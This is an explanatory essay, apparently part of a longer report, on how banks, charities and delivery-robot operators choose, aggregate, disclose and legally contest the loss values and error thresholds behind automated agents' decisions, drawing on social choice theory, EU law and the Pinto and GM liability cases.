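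OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) collected rankings from about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. A language model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec. The people and the model agreed about 80 percent of the time, and disagreed mostly over political, sexual or graphic content and over criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences, because the model that applied it had already learned from data about human preferences.

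OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest as unfeasible or wrong in principle. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants. It also acknowledges that they judged each case in isolation. Someone could prefer a model that writes erotica, for example, without having considered children's safety.

Neither exercise gave the public control. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, argues that the thoroughness of Anthropic's January 2026 constitution makes questions that should stay open to public debate look settled. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in ways to collect public feedback.

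The newest effort, a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans that Anthropic (2026) published in June, is far larger but less specific. Of the respondents, 64 percent feared that AI would cause job losses, and 48 percent put curing diseases among their top three hopes. Such answers might influence a company's priorities, but an agent can't use them to decide how many false alarms to accept.

### Asking the same person again

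All these methods assume that people would give roughly the same answers next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions were repeated in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. The main experiments had 30 and 82 participants.

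In the larger study, people gave their usual answer to the easy repeated questions at least 99 percent of the time. One hard question was a choice between a patient who would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited 5 years, and another who would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited 3 years. The answers split 53 to 47, and on average people gave their own usual answer 86 percent of the time. Across both studies, 10 to 18 percent of answers to hard questions differed from the person's usual one.

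That understates how often a single survey would mislead. If someone gives their usual answer 86 percent of the time, two of their randomly chosen answers will disagree about 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). People's answers were less stable on questions they found difficult, where an organiser most needs their help.

Random changes of mind partly cancel out in a large group, and Boerstler and colleagues didn't measure whether the group's overall verdict changed. But food recipients had only a handful of representatives in the Pittsburgh project, too few for random changes to cancel out reliably. A larger group also wouldn't cancel out a shift caused by the format of the questions. For example, one of the charity's staff favoured poor areas when writing rules but short journeys when comparing pairs.

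### Three ratios and one threshold

Suppose the bank asks three groups of customers for a cost ratio. Market traders, who need their accounts every day, consider a missed fraud and a wrongful freeze equally bad and choose 1. Salaried customers choose 4. Retired customers, who could never replace their savings, choose 40. Their ideal thresholds are 50 percent, 20 percent and about 2.4 percent.

| How the bank combines the answers | Combined ratio | Threshold |
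|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ratios | 15 | 6.25% |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 5.4 | 15.6% |
| Median | 4 | 20% |
| Mean of the thresholds | 3.1 | 24.1% |
| Mean of the inverse ratios | 2.4 | 29.8% |

The top and bottom rows use the same opinions. The mean of 1, 4 and 40 is 15. But the bank could equally have asked how bad a wrongful freeze is compared with a missed fraud. The answers would then have been 1, 1/4 and 1/40, with a mean of 0.425, or about 2.4 when converted back to the original ratio. Reversing the question moves the threshold from 6.25 to 29.8 percent, so a plain average depends on which error the bank uses as its unit.

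The geometric mean, the cube root of 1 × 4 × 40, doesn't have this problem. Reversing every ratio reverses the result, so the threshold stays at 15.6 percent. The threshold from the median doesn't change either. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't make either answer fair, because a ratio leaves out how much is at stake for each group.

### Stakes and numbers

A trader and a retired customer both compare the two errors with each other, and neither says how bad either error is in absolute terms. Suppose the bank finds out:

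| Group | Loss from a wrongful freeze | Loss from a missed fraud | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | $400 | $400 | 1 |
| Salaried | $50 | $200 | 4 |
| Retired | $20 | $800 | 40 |

If each group makes a third of the doubtful payments, the bank can add up the columns. The losses are 470 dollars for freezes and 1,400 for frauds, so the combined ratio is about 3 and the threshold is 25 percent. If retired customers make eight of every ten doubtful payments and the other groups make one each, the totals are 610 and 7,000 dollars, and the threshold falls to 8 percent even though nobody's answers have changed.

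Adding up losses also explains the puzzle about averages. If the groups are of equal size, the mean of the ratios is correct when a wrongful freeze is equally bad for every group, and the mean of the inverse ratios is correct when a missed fraud is. A bank that takes either average has assumed something about how one customer's loss compares with another's, probably without noticing. It can use the geometric mean to avoid choosing between these assumptions, but it still won't know how customers' losses compare.

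That information is hard to get. As with the VSL, dollar amounts are a poor guide when people differ in wealth, and customers have a reason to exaggerate if they know the bank will add up their answers.

Sometimes no group is harmed by both kinds of error. A delivery robot that stops too readily delays its customer, and one that stops too late injures a pedestrian. If the operator asked both people for a cost ratio, each might give an extreme answer. The operator would learn more by asking the customer how bad a delay is and the pedestrian how bad an injury is. It would then compare the two harms itself, openly.

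### What voting allows

Social choice theory studies how to turn individual preferences into a group decision, and its results for a single threshold are encouraging. Each group has an ideal threshold and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that in such cases the median ideal wins a majority vote against any alternative. Here the median is 20 percent, which would beat 50 percent with the votes of salaried and retired customers, and 2.4 percent with the votes of salaried customers and traders.

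The median also gives people no reason to exaggerate. If retired customers claim a ratio of 400 instead of 40, the mean ratio rises to 135 and the threshold drops from 6.25 to 0.7 percent. With the geometric mean, the threshold drops from 15.6 to 7.9 percent, and with the median it stays at 20 percent. For the same reason, the median ignores how strongly the retired customers feel. If they made up more than half of the voters and all gave the same ratio, the median would equal that ratio regardless of everyone else's answers.

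Voting becomes less reliable when the options don't lie on a line. Suppose that three groups of equal size rank what the agent could do about a doubtful payment, and that the third group consists of people whose relatives read their messages:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | Let it go | Ask | Freeze |
| Salaried | Ask | Freeze | Let it go |
| People with prying relatives | Freeze | Let it go | Ask |

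Whichever option the bank picks, two of the three groups would prefer a different one. Two groups prefer allowing the payment over asking, two prefer asking over freezing the payment, and two prefer freezing it over allowing it.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all four of these conditions: it works for every set of rankings, it respects unanimous preferences, it doesn't give one person all the power, and it ranks any two options without regard to how people rank a third. The Borda rule fails the last condition. If three people rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A, then B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. If C drops out, A wins by 3 points to 2. At the food charity, a pantry that had no chance of getting a delivery could therefore affect which of two others received it.

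Arrow's theorem applies to rankings. Adding up losses uses more information than rankings contain and avoids the cycle, but someone must then judge how much one person's loss counts relative to another's.

### Deliberation, bargaining and separate thresholds

Discussion can help before anyone votes. Traders might explain that a freeze is disastrous only because it lasts two days, and the bank might find that it can cut this to an hour. That would change the costs, which averaging people's answers can't do. Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that deliberation can also bring people closer to agreeing on what the main dimension of a dispute is, which makes cycles less likely. But discussion doesn't always produce agreement, and confident speakers may dominate it.

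In bargaining, groups trade concessions, and the outcome depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Suppose payments are spread evenly over all probabilities of fraud and the bank keeps its threshold of 5.9 percent unless everyone accepts a change. Raising it to 20 percent would save the traders about 42 dollars a payment on average and cost the retired customers about 12. The retired customers can refuse, though they might agree if the bank promised to refund their fraud losses. The traders have little to offer them directly. Vineis and colleagues' framework includes compromise rules from bargaining theory and related fields. These rules can balance stated interests, but a group with a weak fallback may still do badly.

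Setting a separate threshold for each group avoids the need for a compromise. For example, if one customer from each group makes a payment with a 10 percent chance of fraud, an agent using a common threshold of 25 percent allows all three payments. The expected losses are 40 dollars for the trader, 20 for the salaried customer and 80 for the retired one, a total of 140. With separate thresholds, the agent freezes only the retired customer's account, which reduces that customer's expected loss to 18 dollars and the total to 78.

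The drawback is that the agent must know which group a customer belongs to. Some retired people run market stalls, and sorting customers by age may break discrimination law. The bank could instead let customers choose between a cautious setting and a relaxed one, after showing them what each would mean in a typical year. The delivery robot's operator can't offer this choice, because the same braking threshold applies to both the customer and the pedestrian.

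### Whether the losers accept the result

Any common threshold will disappoint someone. Fulay and colleagues tested what makes people accept a decision they dislike. They asked 181 Americans to vote on three workplace policies, such as a $30 hourly minimum wage, and then told every participant that the decision had gone against them. Before seeing the result, about half explored a display of other people's positions, where they could read and hear about the experiences behind them.

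Among people who had not been interviewed beforehand, the display increased trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Their stated willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their support for the policies barely changed, so they seem to have become more accepting of the decision without being persuaded.

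An AI system had also interviewed about half of the participants for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. The interview made people feel more heard, but it reduced the effect of the display on trust from 0.71 to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had put more into the process were more upset by losing. If so, a bank that interviews customers at length and then overrules them may gain less goodwill than it expects.

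The experiment also gives a reason to be suspicious when people accept an outcome. The decisions weren't real, and Fulay and colleagues had selected the crowd in the display so that its average opinion matched the result they wanted to announce, but people still trusted the outcome more. A bank could use the same technique to make customers content with a threshold that suits only the bank, so someone independent should be able to compare what customers see with the full set of answers.

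## Challenging a loss value once the agent is in use

However carefully a bank consults its customers, its agent will still freeze some honest people's accounts. A market trader who can't pay the rent because of a freeze might object to the decision, to the threshold behind it, or to the bank having chosen the threshold alone. Each objection calls for a different change:

| The trader's complaint | What would have to change |
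|---|---|
| "That payment was honest." | The decision about this account |
| "You freeze accounts too readily." | The threshold and the loss values behind it |
| "You had no right to decide that by yourselves." | Who sets the loss values, and by what procedure |

Contestation means challenging a loss value, or a decision based on one, with some chance of changing it. Most complaints procedures cover only the first row of the table.

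### Winning an appeal

Suppose the bank uses its original threshold of 5.9 percent, and 1,000 payments a month each have a 6 percent chance of being fraudulent. The agent freezes all 1,000 accounts, and 940 of the customers are honest. If 94 of them appeal, staff look at the evidence, see that the payments are genuine and release all 94 accounts. The threshold stays the same, so the next month the agent freezes another 940 honest customers' accounts.

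By the bank's loss values, each freeze was the right choice at the time, even though the customer turned out to be honest. A 6 percent chance of fraud is above the threshold for a freeze. The staff who hear appeals decide whether a particular customer is honest, and nobody has asked them whether 5 dollars is a fair cost for a wrongful freeze.

Appeals can raise the threshold indirectly because they cost the bank money. If one wrongly frozen customer in ten appeals and each appeal costs 10 dollars in staff time, the average cost of a false alarm rises from 5 dollars to 6. If the bank updates its cost table, the threshold rises to 7 percent and the agent lets all 1,000 payments through. But the increase reflects the cost of handling complaints, not the harm to customers. If the bank made its complaints form so hard to find that only one customer in a hundred appealed, the threshold would fall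 to just under 6 percent and the agent would freeze the accounts again.

Appeals also reveal only one kind of mistake. A customer who loses money because the agent let a scam through has no freeze to appeal, so a bank that adjusted its threshold using appeals alone would learn about false alarms but not missed scams.

Contesting who made the choice is easier when the law prescribes a procedure. In 2018 an Arkansas judge stopped the state from using an algorithm that had cut many disabled people's hours of home care, because officials had adopted it without proper public notice. The ruling didn't determine how many hours anyone should receive. A private bank usually has no duty to consult anyone before it chooses a cost ratio, so the trader can't challenge the ratio on similar grounds.

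### What a challenger needs to know

To contest the threshold, the trader first needs the loss values and a list of whose costs they cover. If the bank discloses that a wrongful freeze counts as 5 dollars, the trader can point out that this figure leaves out the 120 dollars the freeze costs the customer.

The trader also needs the error rates for each group of customers. Suppose the bank's records look like this:

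| | Traders | Salaried customers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest payments | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest payments frozen | 260 | 40 |
| Fraudulent payments | 400 | 400 |
| Fraudulent payments let through | 40 | 260 |

The agent makes 300 mistakes in each group, but an honest trader's payment is 6.5 times as likely to lead to a freeze as an honest salaried customer's. Publishing only the overall error rate of 2.9 percent would hide this difference. Traders' irregular payments might look more suspicious, or someone might have set a lower threshold for traders. A trader can't tell which without seeing the loss values and thresholds as well as the errors.

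The record should also show who set each value and when. Managers may change a threshold during a busy week, and a provider may update the agent's model. Someone whose account the agent froze in March needs to know which settings were in force then and who has the authority to defend them.

### Secrecy and the error profile

Companies often refuse to disclose such information, saying that it is a trade secret or that people would use it to cheat. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that regulators shouldn't take either claim at face value. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acting for others can pursue their own interests because the others can't see what they are doing. Cofone and Strandburg treat public bodies, and many companies that make important decisions about people, as acting partly on the public's behalf. These organisations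 may choose a trade-off that suits them, and secrecy helps them avoid justifying it.

The remedy starts with an error profile, which gives the rate of each kind of mistake for each significant group. For important decisions, Cofone and Strandburg want compulsory disclosure of this profile and of how outcomes differ between groups. These disclosures do not reveal how a system works, so they do not help competitors copy it or cheats exploit it.

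If the errors are heavily lopsided, or fall differently on different groups, the organisation should have to explain why. There may be a good reason. Criminal courts would rather acquit ten guilty people than convict one innocent person, and wrongly refusing food stamps to a hungry family is worse than wrongly granting them. But an organisation might also prefer mistakes its managers never notice, or refuse people because approving them would mean providing a service. Unless it can give a satisfactory explanation, it should have to disclose more.

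One of their examples is PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen. An analysis they cite found that 99.4 to 99.9 percent of its predictions were false alarms, depending on the type of crime. Police departments that buy such software complain if it misses a crime, but the people it wrongly brings under suspicion aren't customers and have no say.

A lopsided error profile is weaker evidence of bad loss values than this example suggests. The two cities in the earlier probation example had the same cost ratio, but City A would miss 75 percent of offenders and City B only 7 percent. An error profile is therefore a good reason to demand an organisation's loss values, but it can't replace them.

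Some organisations will say they don't know their error rates. Cofone and Strandburg would count this against them, and would let regulators ban systems whose makers can't produce an estimate. This requirement is reasonable for a fraud detector but harder to apply to an agent that does long, varied tasks, because people may disagree about what counts as an error. Cofone and Strandburg suggest looking for a consistent bias in one direction instead, though they developed the method mainly for yes-or-no decisions.

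### Would disclosure help people cheat?

Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as behaviour that gets someone a benefit they don't deserve. Disclosure can also help people in ways that society should welcome. After disclosure, a job applicant might lie about their experience, remove a detail that the software wrongly treats as a weakness, or take a course that makes them better at the job. Only the lie is gaming, but an organisation that has to provide a service to everyone it approves may want to prevent all three.

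The risk of gaming depends on how accurate the system is, because very accurate systems are usually hard to game and very inaccurate ones aren't worth protecting. Suppose a charity wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it asks for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, few impostors will bother to qualify, even if the charity publishes the rule. If it asks for only ten hours in total, anybody can qualify, but that rule was a poor test of devotion even before anyone gamed it.

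For the remaining systems, those of middling quality, Cofone and Strandburg accept that the worry about gaming can be real. They would publish the parts that people can't easily exploit, such as the role of characteristics nobody can change, and show the rest to an auditor, a regulator or a court. They also recommend checking whether an organisation's behaviour is consistent with its argument for secrecy. An organisation that seems untroubled by already giving many people benefits they don't deserve is unconvincing when it says it needs secrecy to prevent this. They concede that a secret system is occasionally the best available, because making it both accurate and hard to game would cost too much.

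Fraud detection is a difficult case because thieves will try to exploit whatever they learn, but loss values are among the safer things to publish. A thief who knows that the bank treats a missed fraud as 16 times as bad as a wrongful freeze still doesn't know how to make a payment look innocent. The detailed rules are riskier to publish, because a thief who learns that the agent asks the customer about any payment above 500 dollars to a new recipient will send 499. The bank could publish its cost ratio and error profile and show the detailed rules only to an auditor.

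### Rights to an explanation in European law

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can contest the decision, give their side and demand that a human intervene. These rights don't include contesting the policy behind the decision, and they don't apply if a member of staff genuinely makes the final choice.

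Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (February 2025), better known as the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets* recounts that Dun & Bradstreet gave her a limited explanation and invoked trade secrecy.

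The court ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. It doesn't have to disclose the algorithm, and a complex formula wouldn't be a sufficient explanation. A company can no longer refuse simply by claiming trade secrecy. If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

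The judges suggested that a company might explain how different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a bank could tell a customer that two more years of steady income would have got them the loan. That might help the customer correct an error or apply again, but it treats the threshold as fixed. To contest a loss value, the customer needs to know how the result would have changed if the *bank* had assigned different costs to its mistakes. A lawyer could argue that the threshold is one of the "principles actually applied", but the court didn't say so.

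The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, someone seriously affected by a deployer's decision can get "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. This right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, including those for recruitment and credit scoring. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions in which a human takes part. However, the annex exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so the trader whose account the bank's agent froze couldn't use this right.

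Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 113*). But the July 2026 amendments (EUR-Lex) postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for the systems in the annex. The amendments don't mention Article 86, so a deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then, and a rejected applicant could reply that the right is already in force. A system already in use before December 2027 may also escape the Act's rules until its design changes significantly, and it is unclear whether a new cost ratio would count as such a change.

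Article 86 of the EU AI Act is likely to have limited practical effect, according to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values. The article covers only high-risk systems, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation. Even if it worked perfectly, it wouldn't entitle people to a different threshold.

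Collective action is better suited to contesting a policy. Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations have been able to bring claims on behalf of many people under the AI Act (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They still have to show that a company broke one of the Act's rules, and choosing a harsh cost ratio isn't in itself a breach. Discrimination law can test the loss value more directly. If an apparently neutral threshold puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, a European court can require the company to show that the threshold is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The company would find that difficult without explaining how bad it thinks each mistake is. But market traders aren't a protected group, and discrimination law doesn't cover a threshold that harms everyone equally.

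### The Hand formula

A court that hears a negligence claim can examine loss values more directly. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The employee who should have been aboard was ashore. Deciding in 1947 whether the barge's owner was partly to blame, Judge Learned Hand wrote that the answer depended on the burden of taking a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the loss the accident would cause (L). The owner is negligent for not taking the precaution if

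B < P × L.

If a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the size of the reduction. Suppose a delivery company could make its robots wait longer before crossing a road. Waiting costs 3 cents per crossing and cuts the chance of injuring a pedestrian from 3 in a million to 1 in a million. An average injury does 50,000 dollars of harm. The precaution prevents an expected loss of

2/1,000,000 × 50,000 = 0.10 dollars,

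or 10 cents, so the company is negligent if its robots don't wait. Waiting even longer might cost another 3 cents and prevent only 1 cent of harm, and the formula wouldn't require that.

The L in this formula is a loss value, and it has to include harm to other people. If the company's cost table put an injury at 10,000 dollars because its insurer would pay the rest, waiting would seem to cost 3 cents and prevent only 2 cents of expected loss. The robots would follow the table and not wait, and the company would be negligent. By not making them wait, it acted as if an injury were a loss of less than 15,000 dollars.

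The formula is more popular with economists and law professors than with courts. American judges usually ask juries what a reasonable person would have done, without giving them an equation. Courts also tend to base compensation for a death largely on the survivors' losses, which are often much less than the value of a statistical life. A company that counts only the damages it expects to pay will therefore take too little care. Many legal systems also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a pedestrian with a broken leg has a better chance than a customer with a frozen account. The customer would probably have to rely on the contract with the bank.

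### Negligence by an AI agent

An agent can't be sued, so the claim has to be about something its provider or deployer did or failed to do. They might have left out a human check, a question to the user or a higher loss value for the harm that occurred. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that ordinary liability law needs only targeted changes to deal with AI, though some lawyers think AI is too unpredictable for it. The paper also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI system, such as the driver of an autonomous car, from those who don't, such as a patient whose hospital uses one without their knowledge. Like the patient, the pedestrian never agreed to the robot's cost table and can't easily avoid its effects.

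Victims must also prove that the company's negligence caused the harm. Suppose the robots brake when they estimate a more than 4 percent chance that someone is in the way, and a court decides that the threshold should have been 1 percent. If the robot logged a 2 percent chance just before the collision, a better loss value would have made it brake. If it logged 0.5 percent, it would have hit the pedestrian under either threshold, and the claim about the loss value fails.

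Agents built on language models often have no such estimate to inspect. An expert could run the agent many times with a different instruction and count how often it makes the same mistake, but this would show only that the instruction changes how likely the mistake is. Herbosch notes that courts already face this problem in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure that proper treatment would have saved the patient.

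The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, makes some of this evidence easier to get. It is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A loss value that contributed to an injury could well be relevant. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses.

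### What the Pinto memo was about

Companies have reason to fear such disclosure. In 1972 a Ford Pinto, a small car with its fuel tank behind the rear axle, stalled on a Californian motorway, was hit from behind by another car and caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was badly burned. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about 2.5 million dollars in compensation and 125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The judge reduced the punitive damages to 3.5 million.

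In 1973, Ford sent the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration a memo arguing against a proposed rule on fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. The memo is popularly remembered as a calculation that paying the victims of Pinto fires would be cheaper than fixing the car for 11 dollars. But it dealt with rollovers instead of rear-end collisions, and it covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from all manufacturers, not just the Pinto. It estimated costs to society and didn't mention what Ford might pay in lawsuits. The law professor Gary Schwartz explained in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991) that the Grimshaw jury never saw the memo.

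The memo's calculation was simple:

| Item | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Total benefit | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of modifying vehicles | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

Ford took its figure of 200,000 dollars per death from the safety regulator. The figure was based mostly on the victim's lost earnings, an approach Schelling had criticised in 1968. Because Ford wrote it down, anyone can test how much the result depends on it. The rule would have been worthwhile if preventing a death was worth more than about 690,000 dollars. Using the Department of Transportation's current value, roughly 2 million dollars in 1973 prices, would have reversed the conclusion.

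None of this clears Ford of blame for the Pinto. The jury heard that the company's own crash tests had shown that the fuel system was weak, and that improvements would have cost a few dollars per car. The appeal court upheld the verdict in 1981 and condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". Ford lost because it knew about the weakness and didn't fix it, but companies concluded that they shouldn't put such calculations on paper.

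### Punishing the calculation

Later cases gave them more reason to think so. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury heard the claims of six people severely burned when the fuel tank of a Chevrolet Malibu caught fire. The jurors saw a 1973 memo in which an engineer at General Motors (GM) estimated that fire deaths cost the company about $2.40 per vehicle. The engineer had multiplied 500 deaths a year by $200,000 and divided by the 41 million GM vehicles on the road. The jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the judge cut to about $1.1 billion.

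A single verdict can't show how much a memo mattered, so Kip Viscusi ran an experiment, reported in "Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?" (2000). Almost 500 jury-eligible adults read about a car maker that had left a dangerous design unchanged. In some versions the company hadn't analysed the risk. In others it had compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save, and decided the change wasn't worthwhile.

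If anything, the analysis made the mock jurors more inclined to award punitive damages, and to award larger sums. Companies that assigned a higher value to life tended to face larger awards, even though a higher value would normally lead a company to make safer products. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring. A juror who reads that the company priced a life at several million dollars may feel that the punishment has to exceed that amount.

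The participants answered a questionnaire individually, whereas a real jury hears witnesses and decides together. Exxon also funded some of the research programme behind the experiment, and in a 2008 case about the Exxon Valdez spill, the US Supreme Court declined to rely on that research because of the funding. The direction of the result is still easy to believe, because it matches Tetlock's finding that people condemn a hospital manager merely for thinking about the price of a child's life.

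The jurors' reaction is partly justified. Knowingly leaving people in danger seems worse than failing to notice the danger, and the law often treats it that way. But a company that never investigates how many people its product will kill isn't more careful than one that does. If juries punish only companies that investigate, they give every company a reason not to investigate.

Writing down an AI agent's loss values lets customers, regulators and courts identify and correct mistakes in them, but the document can also become the most damaging exhibit at a trial. Suppose a company thinks it has a 5 percent chance of facing a jury, and expects a written analysis to add 10 million dollars to the award. The analysis then has an expected cost of 500,000 dollars, not counting the work of producing it. The company can avoid this by telling the agent to "use good judgement", although the agent will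 still act on implied loss values. Outsiders can estimate these through testing, but only if they know there is something to test, and they would have no document showing who chose the values. Outsiders learned of Meta's 95 percent threshold for banning advertisers only because somebody leaked internal documents to journalists.

Silence about a risk can do more harm than bad publicity. In 2014 GM recalled millions of cars because a faulty ignition switch could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. The company's compensation fund eventually linked the fault to 124 deaths. A 2008 training presentation had advised staff to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports. In "Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions" (2015), Viscusi says GM did not think systematically about safety because courts are hostile to companies that analyse risk. This explanation is hard to prove, since a large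 company can ignore a cheap faulty part for many reasons, but the advice to staff shows that GM worried about how its documents would look.

### Reference values, safe harbours and audits

One remedy is for a public body to publish official loss values for companies to use. A company would no longer have to invent a price for a broken leg, and people could contest the value in one place instead of suing each deployer. But using a regulator's figure of 200,000 dollars for a life didn't protect Ford's reputation. In one version of Viscusi's experiment, the company used federal regulators' value of life and didn't receive more lenient treatment either. Official values also become outdated, as the 200,000 dollars did, and exist for only a few of the harms an agent can cause.

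Viscusi proposes that companies should use a realistic value of a statistical life, much higher than the sums in the old memos, and that a legal safe harbour should protect them when they do. The protection could cover only punitive damages, so that victims would still receive compensation. It would have to depend on the company following its analysis, because a careful calculation that managers ignored should count against them.

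A company could still abuse a safe harbour by combining the official loss value with a probability that suits it. The delivery company could accept the figure of 50,000 dollars for an injury but claim that waiting longer reduces the risk by only 0.5 in a million, not 2 in a million. The expected benefit of waiting would fall from 10 cents to 2.5 cents, and the robots wouldn't wait. Underestimating the probability by three-quarters has the same effect as underestimating the loss by three-quarters, but would be harder for outsiders to notice.

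Outside auditors could compare the company's predictions with its accident records and test whether the agent behaves as its stated loss values imply. The company could also show them details that would be risky to publish because they would help thieves or competitors. But Cofone and Strandburg warn that every intermediary creates another principal-agent problem. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to find few problems, and few auditors understand both the technology and the business it serves.

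A confidential audit report would not make it easier for the trader or the pedestrian to challenge a loss value. It would therefore make sense to protect companies from punitive damages only if they publish their loss values and error profiles in advance, with dates and the names of those responsible, and let an independent auditor check the probabilities. Under this rule, a delivery company that had published a cost ratio of 24, which gives a threshold of 4 percent, might still lose in court to a pedestrian who showed that the ratio should have been 99. The company would have to pay for the injury and change the ratio, but it would not owe punitive damages for having written the number down. A competitor that had only told its robots to "be careful" would not be protected, because it would have no loss values to publish.
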